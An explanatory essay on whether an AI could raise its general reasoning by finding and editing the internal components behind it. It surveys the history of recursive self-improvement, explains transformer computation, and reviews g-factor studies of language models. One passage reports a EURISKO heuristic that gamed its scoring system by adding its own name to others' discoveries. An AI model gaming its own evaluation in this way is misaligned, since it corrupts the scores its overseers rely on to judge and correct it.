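# Whether an AI could raise its general reasoning ability by finding and changing the parts responsible for it

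## The proposal and the background it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could raise its own abilities and then use them to make further improvements. Most accounts don't specify exactly what the system would change. One possibility is that performance on very different tasks depends partly on something the tasks have in common. If an AI could find that common factor inside itself and change it directly, it would get better at both algebra and contract law without studying either.

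Put this way, the proposal is a chain of five claims:

1. Something general limits performance, so that failures on quite unlike tasks often have the same cause.
2. The AI can find that cause, either among its own components or in the activity they produce.
3. The AI can change it without breaking the rest.
4. The gain carries over to tasks on which nobody tuned the change.
5. The AI can repeat the process, and later rounds still yield something.

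Any of these can fail while the others hold. The common cause might be the size of the system or the amount of text it was trained on, in which case there is a general limit but no particular part responsible for it. Or a researcher might find a component whose removal ruins every kind of reasoning and be no closer to improving it, just as a car won't run without its fuel pump but doesn't go faster with a second one.

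Several ordinary ways of getting better results from an AI are easy to confuse with changing the parts responsible for its general reasoning. One is practice on a single task. Training a model on ten thousand chess puzzles changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and makes it better at chess, but any benefit to its algebra is a by-product. A better prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Telling a model to check its arithmetic may well raise its score, but the model already had the ability, and the improvement disappears when the instruction is removed. Much the same is true of spending more computation on each answer. A model that can write ten pages of working, or that answers twenty times and keeps the most common answer, will usually do better than the same model making one short attempt.

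Prompts and extra computation often affect performance in many subjects, so an experimenter can mistake their effects for a change in general ability. For example, if an internal change only makes a model write longer answers, its scores may rise in both mathematics and law. This will look like a gain in general ability until someone compares the original and changed models using answers of equal length.

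*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts two things as recursive self-improvement. An AI may take its own files as input and improve them, or it may build an entirely new AI. The proposal is for an AI to change itself, while most of the older literature is about AIs building their replacements.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The improvement comes through successor machines, so the argument doesn't depend on which part of a mind matters most. Good did think that human memory is more remarkable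 for recall than for storage, and guessed that simulating human recall would be a big step toward ultraintelligence. Good also expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry that someone else would teach by positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of later practice.

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat made the first serious attempt at a program that improved its own methods. In the 1970s he wrote AM, which started with elementary ideas about sets and a couple of hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. AM arrived at numbers and then at prime numbers. After that it slowed down, partly because heuristics about sets fitted the newer concepts badly. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same format as its concepts, so one heuristic could narrow, generalise or delete another. Each heuristic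 had a score for how much it had contributed. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a tournament of the wargame Traveller, and won both times.

EURISKO stalled too, and Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in a 1983 paper. AM had stored its mathematical concepts as short definitions in the programming language Lisp. Lisp happens to suit mathematics, so a small random change to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were longer and fit Lisp less well, so small changes to them mostly produced junk. Lenat could improve the results by designing a better format by hand, but the aim was for the program to make such improvements itself.

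A second difficulty was that one heuristic EURISKO had generated reached nearly the highest possible score, although all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to protect a small core of code so that the heuristics could not change it. Any system that both changes itself and scores those changes needs similar protection.

Around 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea under the name "seed AI", a program that its makers design from the start to understand and rewrite itself. Neural networks looked like poor candidates because nobody had built them for that purpose. In an online debate in late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether generally intelligent AIs would improve their own capabilities quickly. Yudkowsky thought a fast, local jump was likely, while Hanson expected many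 improvements to accumulate gradually. One would also expect gradual improvement if ability consists of many separate pieces with no common part worth changing.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines the "bootstrap fallacy", a dictum among AI researchers that it is a mistake to think a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall grants that the history of AI supports the dictum. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and EURISKO came closest to overcoming these limits. A theoretical argument also supports the dictum. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it general but hopelessly slow, so any usable learner has limited generality. If that is right,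 we should expect an AI that strengthens itself on one range of tasks to get worse at others.

Hall replies mainly by pointing to the scientific community. Individual scientists often have the wrong bias and get stuck, but a community can search among biases, and there is no obvious upper bound on what science can learn. Hall's second example is evolution, which, judging by AM, should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, though probably only for a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. This argument answers the claim of impossibility well but gives the proposal less support, because science advanced by accumulating knowledge and methods while scientists' brains stayed the same. Hall also notes that a mind able to build its equal is not necessarily able to improve without limit, which bears on whether self-improvement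 can be repeated.

One of Hall's reasons for calm no longer holds. Automatic programming was so backward in 2007 that Hall expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers before they worked as programmers. Programming is now among the things AI does best.

Kaj Sotala, who wrote a series of papers on the advantages a digital mind might have over a human one, comes nearer to the proposal in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (2010). Sotala observes that human performance in many domains correlates with a general factor, a single number that summarises a person's scores across many tests. Some psychologists relate this factor to working memory, and an AI's equivalent of working memory might be far larger than ours. But Sotala makes this point while discussing faster hardware. Sotala discusses self-improvement separately, in terms of removing biases and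 rewriting algorithms, and does not connect it to the general factor.

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) describes the procedure in more detail. A digital mind would have to understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. It could then try modifications on thousands or even millions of copies of itself, test each copy over a long period and delete those that had not improved. Many of the gains Sotala has in mind, however, come from new modules for particular kinds of problem, which Sotala says work much better than general ones. Sotala also raises the more basic question of whether intelligence has a compact core that a theory could describe or is a collection of separate tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, Sotala expects that improving a mind might be difficult and slow.

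The closest thing to a direct statement of the proposal is Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which suggests that people differ in how fast they learn because they differ in working memory, control of attention and long-term memory. Sotala finds it "at least plausible" that theoretical research and in-house experiments could improve whatever the counterparts of these are in an AI. In the preprint, Sotala distinguishes working memory in this sense from computer memory, since giving more memory to a computer that simulates a brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. What matters may be how well a mind separates relevant from irrelevant information, which is closer to software. Sotala thus suggests that an AI might lift a general limit on its ability, but leaves open how it would locate that limit inside itself and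 how anyone would check that the gain was general.

### How a language model computes an answer

None of these writers was thinking of large language models, which are the systems people can now try the proposal on. It is easiest to see how such a model works from a small example, the question "What is 17 × 6 + 5?"

The model's software first cuts the question into tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. This question might have about eight. A table then supplies a list of numbers for each token, which is the token's hidden state as it enters the network. In this example, each list has 4,096 numbers, a common size for a small model.

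The hidden states go through a stack of layers, say 32, each consisting of two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it calculates how relevant every token up to that point is, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in these proportions. The hidden state at the question mark can then reflect the 17, the multiplication sign and the 6 a few tokens earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large grid of numbers, sets most of the negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies what remains by a second grid to return to 4,096 numbers. If a model has anything like a multiplication table, much of it is probably in the MLP blocks.

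Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. With h₀ for the list that enters the first layer, and a and m for what the attention and MLP blocks of each layer contribute, the hidden state after the last layer is

h₃₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₂ + m₃₂)

A hidden state is therefore a running sum. An early layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can also remove a single block's contribution or add their own list of numbers, and the remaining layers will work from the altered sum.

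After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For example, "107" might get 40 per cent and "102", the result of stopping halfway, 25 per cent. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again to get the next one. Each run is called a forward pass. A forward pass doesn't change the weights, so nothing from the question remains in the model once the text is gone.

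The weights are the numbers in the grids and tables. In this example, the attention block of each layer has four grids of 4,096 by 4,096, and the MLP block has two of 4,096 by 16,384. Each layer therefore has about 201 million weights, and the 32 layers have 6.4 billion, two thirds of them in the MLP blocks. Leading models are far larger. Nobody chose these numbers by hand and none of them is labeled, so an AI inspecting its own weights starts with very little information about what they do.

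Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token of some text, and a quantity called the loss measures how badly it did: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. With 40 per cent on "107" the loss is about 0.92, and with 90 per cent it would be about 0.11. The gradient is a calculation that gives, for every weight at once, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

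w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage the model writes whole solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the gradient serves to make successful solutions more probable. At no point does the procedure have to establish which weights matter for arithmetic alone and which for reasoning in general. It only needs to know how each weight affects the loss on the examples at hand.

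To produce "107" as its first token, the model has to do both the multiplication and the addition within 32 layers. It can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it writes adds another forward pass. If it first writes "17 × 6 = 102", the attention blocks can read 102 from the text in later passes, and only the addition is left. Developers now train models to reason this way before they answer, and on a hard problem the reasoning may run to many thousands of tokens.

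Whoever runs a model sets a token limit, which caps the combined length of its written reasoning and answer. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it gives no answer, which normally counts as a wrong answer on a test. The problem may have needed more reasoning than the limit allowed, or the model may have been looping, repeating the same few lines until it was cut off. A model that can solve 70 out of 100 problems but loops on 20 of those 70 scores 50. Fixing the looping alone would raise its score to 70, and might also raise its scores in every other subject where it loops, without improving any individual step of its reasoning.

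## What a general factor in test scores measures

The proposal assumes that something general limits performance, so that failures on unlike tasks often have the same cause. Most of the evidence people offer for this assumption is statistical. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He thought that a single underlying quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence, explained this pattern. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many countries and with many different sets of tests.

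Researchers now run the same analysis on language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks as the tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models.

### Calculating the factor

Suppose that N models have each taken K tests. The tests may use different units and differ in difficulty, so the first step is to standardise the scores. From model i's score on test j, the researcher subtracts the average score on that test and divides by the standard deviation s:

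z_ij = (x_ij − mean_j) / s_j

A value of +1 now means one standard deviation better than the average model, whatever the test.

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the standardised scores on the two tests are identical, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The K × K table of these values is the correlation matrix R, which has ones on the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself.

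The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the K scores that varies most from model to model, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to one. This sum is the first principal component. Its list of weights v solves the equation

R v = λ v

for the largest possible λ, which is called the first eigenvalue and equals the variance of the weighted sum. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total is K and the component's share of it is λ/K. Putting a model's scores into the weighted sum gives its general score. The loading of test j is √λ · v_j, which is the correlation between that test and the general score. (Some papers call the weights themselves loadings.)

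The case in which every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r can be done by hand. No test is special, so the weights must all be equal. Each row of R contains a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r, and multiplying it by equal weights gives

λ = 1 + (K − 1)r

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.875, λ is 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5. The first component therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 5 units of variance, or 90 per cent.

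These percentages need careful reading because a short set of tests makes the factor look a little stronger. At r = 0.45, which is about average for human mental tests, the formula gives a share of 56 per cent for five tests and 50 per cent for twelve. Even five tests with no correlation at all give 20 per cent, because each of the five components then has an equal share.

With few models, chance correlations can inflate the first component too. The standard check is parallel analysis, in which the researcher repeatedly shuffles each test's scores among the models, which removes any real relationship between the tests, and recalculates the eigenvalues each time. A component counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95 per cent of the eigenvalues for the same component in the shuffled data.

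Many studies use factor analysis, a close relative of this procedure. A principal component summarises all the variation in the scores, including whatever is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis tries to separate the two. In its simplest form, which *AI Cartography* (2026) writes out for individual benchmark questions, each score is a loading times the general factor, plus an error:

z_ij = ℓ_j · g_i + e_ij

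The factor then explains a share ℓ² of the variance in each test, and its overall share is the average of these squares. For the five tests above, that average is 87.5 per cent instead of 90.

### Results for language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the public repository Hugging Face, then cut the sample to 591 because many were near-copies of one another, which could have inflated the correlations. The twelve tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, while human tests typically average 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

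If twelve tests correlated at 0.73, their first principal component would explain about 75 per cent of the variance. The figure of 66 per cent is lower because Ilić and Gignac used a factor model in which the knowledge and reading tests also shared a second, narrower factor. A combination of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions loaded most highly on the general factor, at 0.96.

Part of the difference from humans arises because the models' scores contain less random error. Some of the tests had thousands of questions, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those in a test battery for humans. None involved spatial reasoning, and nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams.

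Newer models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, which included tests of programming, long documents and the use of software tools. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even the lowest loading means that the factor explains 59 per cent of the variance in scores on that test.

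The same paper introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark adapted from tests that neuropsychologists give to people. One part uses Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. Psychologists regard these puzzles as a good measure of human reasoning. But across the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks. With so few models, that figure could easily be far off. *CogBattery* (2026), which also gives models cognitive tasks instead of the usual benchmarks, found that the first component explained 39 per cent of the variance and that a second one passed parallel analysis. Much of the factor's strength seems to depend on testing models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks usually contain.

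*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure. For 19 models scored on five benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science), the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. Its five weights were between 0.44 and 0.46. Equal correlations would make each weight 0.447, so the worked example is close to the real data.

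Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks. The share was 92 per cent for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for seven models from the following six months, and 64 per cent for models from September 2024 onward, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. Krakauer interprets this as the general factor breaking up as models specialise.

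The last period contains only four models, too few for parallel analysis. With seven models and four tests, shuffled scores reach a share of 64 per cent about one time in twenty, and with four models they would reach it more often. A somewhat better comparison uses all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. In that comparison the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, but both periods came before the reasoning models, so reasoning models can't have caused the drop. It may have happened because models were approaching full marks on the easier benchmarks. Once most models score around 90 per cent on a test, the differences between them are small and mostly noise, so the correlations fall even if the models are no more specialised than before.

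### What remains after the general factor

Some people find one number convenient whatever causes the correlations. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

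expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope a is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score about 73 per cent. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

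The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it has no maximum. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to reflect broad ability rather than a particular skill. A model that excels in one specialty can still score low.

A single number summarizes a model's benchmark scores well, but not perfectly. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component explained about half the variance in the data behind the index, and that a second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps,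 but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which gave the component its name, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, so the remaining variation seems to reflect what developers chose to work on.

Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction produces an average like this by itself, though Krakauer takes the result as evidence of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming. When the weights are nearly equal, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on some tests has to be below it on others. With K tests, this makes the average correlation about −1/(K − 1), which is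 −0.25 for five tests. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

The scores probably have more than one dimension, but the extra ones add little in practice. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component explained 79 per cent of the variance, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. Zhu then left out each of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance in the left-out scores. Using three factors raised this to 81 per cent, but the advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods.

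Studies still find different numbers of factors. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), for example, one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, but up to three factors explain more than would be expected by chance. The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on measuring AI abilities, attributes such disagreements to changes in which models researchers study and to benchmark sets that cover only some kinds of task.

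### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Models differ in many ways that could raise or lower all their scores at once, most obviously in size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of weights and its general score, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion weights. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 kinds of reasoning task on a public leaderboard. The dominant factor explained 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance, and size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a stand-in for size.

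The number of weights in a model explains part of the correlation between tasks, but models with the same number of weights also tend to be better or worse across tasks. After Kearns adjusted the scores for the number of weights, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. The finding of one dominant factor also depended on the scale of the scores. When Kearns transformed them with an S-shaped curve, two similarly large factors replaced the single one, even without adjusting for the number of weights.

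Developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't publish their size, so studies of those models use release date instead. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including both GPT-2 and a current model in a sample will make nearly any two benchmarks correlate. To correct for this, a researcher can predict each score from the release date and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This correction lowered Krakauer's 90 per cent to 77. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for half the variation in the leading factor, and the correction lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop is highly uncertain, with an interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

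It is also not obvious that one should remove the effect of date. Zhu notes that later models have better data and training methods, so the correction also removes real progress. The same goes for size, since larger models may really reason better. We can still use the corrections to estimate how much of the factor might come from things an AI can't change by adjusting one of its parts, such as when it was trained and on what data.

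Shared training data is harder to study. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of this text, or on a cleaner version of it, will probably know more about both law and chemistry, even if it stores and uses the two kinds of knowledge separately. Krakauer lists shared training data among the possible sources of the correlations. Nobody has measured its contribution across a large sample, because developers disclose too little about their data.

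Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and can train for them. A company with a large budget can buy practice material for mathematics, programming and science in the same year, and its scores in all three will rise together as a result. Epoch AI acknowledges that training for benchmarks can make its index overestimate some models, and reports some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights do more of it. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has learned through training on similar material.

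Even test conditions can create a general difference between models, since looping and token limits can lower a model's scores in every subject. Haznitrama and colleagues found that two models used up their output limits on the matrix puzzles, so they turned off those models' reasoning for that test. If the models had reached their limits on all ten benchmarks, their lower scores would have appeared as low general ability in a factor analysis.

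### Differences between models and parts of a model

Even if someone solved all these problems and found a strong general factor among models of equal size, released in the same month and trained on the same text, it would still describe differences between models. This is the main limit on its use to the proposal, because an AI that wants to improve itself needs to know what limits performance inside one model.

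A part can be essential to all reasoning without contributing to the factor. The models in these samples rely on attention blocks or something similar, and removing these would ruin a model's scores on every test. But a part that works equally well in all the models cannot explain why some score higher than others, and the correlations behind the factor reflect only such differences.

A strong general factor can also appear without any particular part behind it. Suppose ten models had the same design, but the first was trained on one trillion tokens of varied text, the second on two trillion, and so on up to ten. The later models would be better at law, algebra and programming, and a principal component analysis of the scores would find an almost perfect general factor. The cause would be the amount of training, whose effects are spread over billions of weights. Epoch AI makes the related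 point that benchmark scores would look much the same whether one deep ability governed all tasks or developers worked on many unrelated abilities at once. Psychologists have a similar dispute about whether g causes people's scores or only summarises them.

A model's general score can change even if the model stays the same. When Krakauer added DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark sample, the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees. This changed the weights on the tests, and therefore the general scores of the models already in the sample. Epoch AI also warns that the index values of older models may move slightly as results for new ones come in.

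The first principal component is a list of K weights, one for each test. It has no entries for layers, attention blocks or hidden states, so an AI could not learn from even an exact list which parts of itself to change.

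## What could produce a general factor, and what each explanation predicts

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people's scores on different tests are correlated. Four of their explanations matter here because each predicts a different result from improving one part of a mind and leaving the rest alone. They disagree first about whether the general factor causes good scores or is only a consequence of them, a distinction that *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* sets out. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) compares a factor that is only a consequence to socioeconomic status. An index of income, education and occupation can be useful, but a higher index doesn't cause a higher income.

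### One shared cause

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Later psychologists proposed candidates that are easier to measure, such as brain size, working memory and the speed of mental operations. The psychologist Arthur Jensen suspected that g was a property that affects all mental processes, most likely their speed. He insisted that it was not itself a mental process.

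If g is a real cause, the factor model z = ℓg + e predicts that raising g by one standard deviation raises each standardised score by that test's loading. With the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found, scores would rise by 0.77 standard deviations on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.94 on GPQA Diamond. This is the best case for the proposal, since one change would raise scores on every test with a positive loading, including tests nobody had considered when making it.

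Brain damage provides the main evidence against a single general ability. Kovacs and Conway point out that an injury to one area can ruin a person's spatial ability but spare their verbal ability, while an injury elsewhere can do the reverse. That shouldn't happen if people use the same ability for both. Jensen's version is harder to refute this way, because a brain could be slow everywhere and also have damage in one place. But nobody has found the property he was looking for. One promising candidate, the condition of the fibres connecting brain regions, explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g.

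### Many small elements

The correlations between test scores don't require a shared cause. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, simulated test scores with dice throws and argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with the presence or absence of general ability.

Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small elements, and each test draws on 600 of them at random. Thomson called the elements "bonds" and never settled what they were. Any given element has a 0.6 chance of belonging to the first test and a 0.6 chance of belonging to the second, so the two tests share about 0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 360 elements. Suppose also that each element works in some people and not in others, independently of the rest, and that a score is simply the number of working elements. The 360 shared elements are then the only reason for the two scores to go together, and the correlation is

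r = 360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows by the same reasoning that two tests that draw on different shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements have a correlation of r = √(p₁p₂).

With twelve such tests, the first principal component would account for 63 per cent of the variance, which is well within the range that studies of language models report. Yet no element is general, because only about two of the 1,000 would belong to all twelve tests, and they would do so by chance and have no special function.

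An AI built like this would gain very little from changing one part. If half its elements work, it scores about 300 on a typical test. Repairing one broken element adds one point, and only on the 60 per cent of tests that use it. To raise its typical score to 330, it would have to find and repair about 50 elements. This is still self-improvement, but it looks more like ordinary training, which adjusts many weights slightly, than like finding the part responsible for reasoning.

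Tredoux defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's theory divides g into pieces without explaining it. To get his correlations, Thomson had to assume that any element can contribute to any test, which makes each element a small piece of general ability. This is a fair objection to the theory as an account of test scores. It matters less here, because an AI can change one large cause in a single step but has to look for a thousand small ones separately.

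Tredoux's other main objection, which is more damaging, is that adding up working elements leaves out how their work is ordered and coordinated. Independent elements could all work on a problem at once, so a harder problem would only need more of them. But real problems often have steps that depend on earlier steps, and something has to coordinate the work.

### Shared processes that act as bottlenecks

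In Kovacs and Conway's theory, each test question requires some processes specific to its subject and some executive processes, which control attention and keep the goal in mind. In one of their examples, people must choose whether 9, 12, 14 or 20 comes next in the series 2, 4, 8. Most people immediately think of 16. To find the answer, 14, they have to suppress the doubling rule and notice that the gaps between the numbers grow by two. Much of the difficulty of this arithmetic question lies in letting go of a wrong idea, which is also necessary in puzzles made of shapes or words.

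Within one domain, such as spatial or verbal processing, a strong process can make up for a weak one. Across domains it can't, so the probability of a correct answer is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_D

If a question has four steps that succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of getting all four right is 0.36. Raising the weakest step to 0.9 lifts this to 0.66, while making one of the strong steps perfect lifts it only to 0.41. Even making all three strong steps perfect would lift it only to 0.5. The weak step is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the result however good the other steps are.

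If many tests share the weak step, fixing it improves the success rate on all of them by the same ratio. In the example the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the AI's success rate on a legal question that uses this step would rise from 20 per cent to 36 per cent. Scores on tests without that step would not change. The gains shrink as more steps are improved. Once all four steps succeed 90 per cent of the time, perfecting any one of them raises the overall success rate from 66 per cent to 73 per cent.

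This explanation is therefore fairly encouraging for the proposal's first round, but less so for later rounds. Several executive processes, each used in a different but overlapping set of tests, are enough to produce a general factor, even if no single process is used in all the tests.

The best illustration in Kovacs and Conway's paper is the psychologist John Duncan's work on "goal neglect". People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read out the letters from one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which stream to follow from then on. People who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test almost always ignored the sign, and people above average almost never did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instructions correctly afterwards. When the experimenters told them about their mistakes after each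 trial, they performed normally.

Losing track of a goal can look like a lack of ability, and a reminder can fix it, much as a better prompt can raise a language model's score. Getting stuck in loops could similarly limit language models' performance.

Evidence from brain damage also gives some support. In one study that Kovacs and Conway describe, damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 6.5 IQ points, where the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain predicted a loss of one. Each of these regions contributed separately, which suggests several shared processes rather than one. The evidence that their effects multiply is less direct.

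Which process limits performance also depends on who takes the test. Kovacs and Conway imagine a reasoning puzzle with coloured shapes. Almost everyone can see the colours, so colour vision explains none of the differences in their scores. Among people with impaired colour vision, though, it could explain most of them. Similarly, improving one step in reasoning may greatly help one AI but do nothing for another that already handles that step well.

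### Abilities that help one another grow

The fourth explanation is about how abilities develop. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed a model from ecology in which species in a lake benefit one another. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism. Each ability grows until it levels off at

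x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

where K_i is the level that ability i would reach by itself, and M_ij is how much it benefits from ability j.

The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every M was 0.05. The K values averaged 3 and were independent of one another, so the simulation contained no shared cause. When growth had finished, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well.

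The formula also gives the effect of a targeted change. With these numbers, a typical ability levels off at 12, because x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x. If one ability's K rises from 3 to 4, that ability levels off at 13.1, and each of the other fifteen rises only to 12.2. Making every M a tenth larger raises all 16 abilities from 12 to about 17. This effect is so large because the simulation is close to the point, at an M of 0.067, where growth would never stop. In a mutualist system, then, the best thing to change is how much learning one subject helps with learning others.

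All of this happens during growth. The nearest counterpart in a language model is a stage of training in which progress on one kind of text makes another kind easier to learn. An edit to a finished model should therefore help with one kind of task at first, and the model's other abilities should improve only after more training.

Under mutualism, an ability's loading on the general factor is also a poor guide to whether improving it would improve the others. Van der Maas and colleagues ran one simulation in which one ability strongly influenced all the others, and another in which all the others strongly influenced that ability. That ability had the highest loading both times, but an AI that improved it would get a broad gain in the first case and a narrow one in the second. They add that changing a single variable in a complex system often has little effect, and that training a person's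 working memory may not raise their general intelligence even though the two correlate highly.

Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning transfers between distant subjects as strongly as mutualism requires, and find the theory more plausible for abilities within one area. Some longitudinal data do fit mutualism, with people who scored higher in either vocabulary or matrix reasoning later gaining more in the other. More than one explanation can also be true, and van der Maas and colleagues themselves think a full account may need elements of several.

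### A few mechanisms or many

People who write about AI have had a similar argument about whether general intelligence rests on a few compact mechanisms or on many specialised ones. Krakauer observes that they have mostly had it without reference to the research on human intelligence.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky relied heavily on comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species separated only a few million years ago and their brains have much the same layout, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Evolution had no time to produce separate machinery for physics, law and engineering, so Yudkowsky inferred that a modest number of changes had improved thinking in general. Hanson credited culture instead. Once people could copy methods from one another, know-how accumulated across populations, and no single brain had to be especially powerful.

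Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from Lenat's work. After EURISKO, Lenat concluded that programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and he started Cyc, an enormous hand-written collection of common-sense facts. Hanson agreed that a mind's contents mattered more than its design. Yudkowsky thought the entries in Cyc were little more than labels that had meaning only for the programmers.

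In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that human evolution shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns to better brains. Hanson wrote in 2014 that "intelligence" is just a name for ability averaged over many mental tasks, which would leave no single thing to improve. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, and within days it surpassed versions that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could replace a large stock of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow problem, and that a general AI might need a great many such tools.

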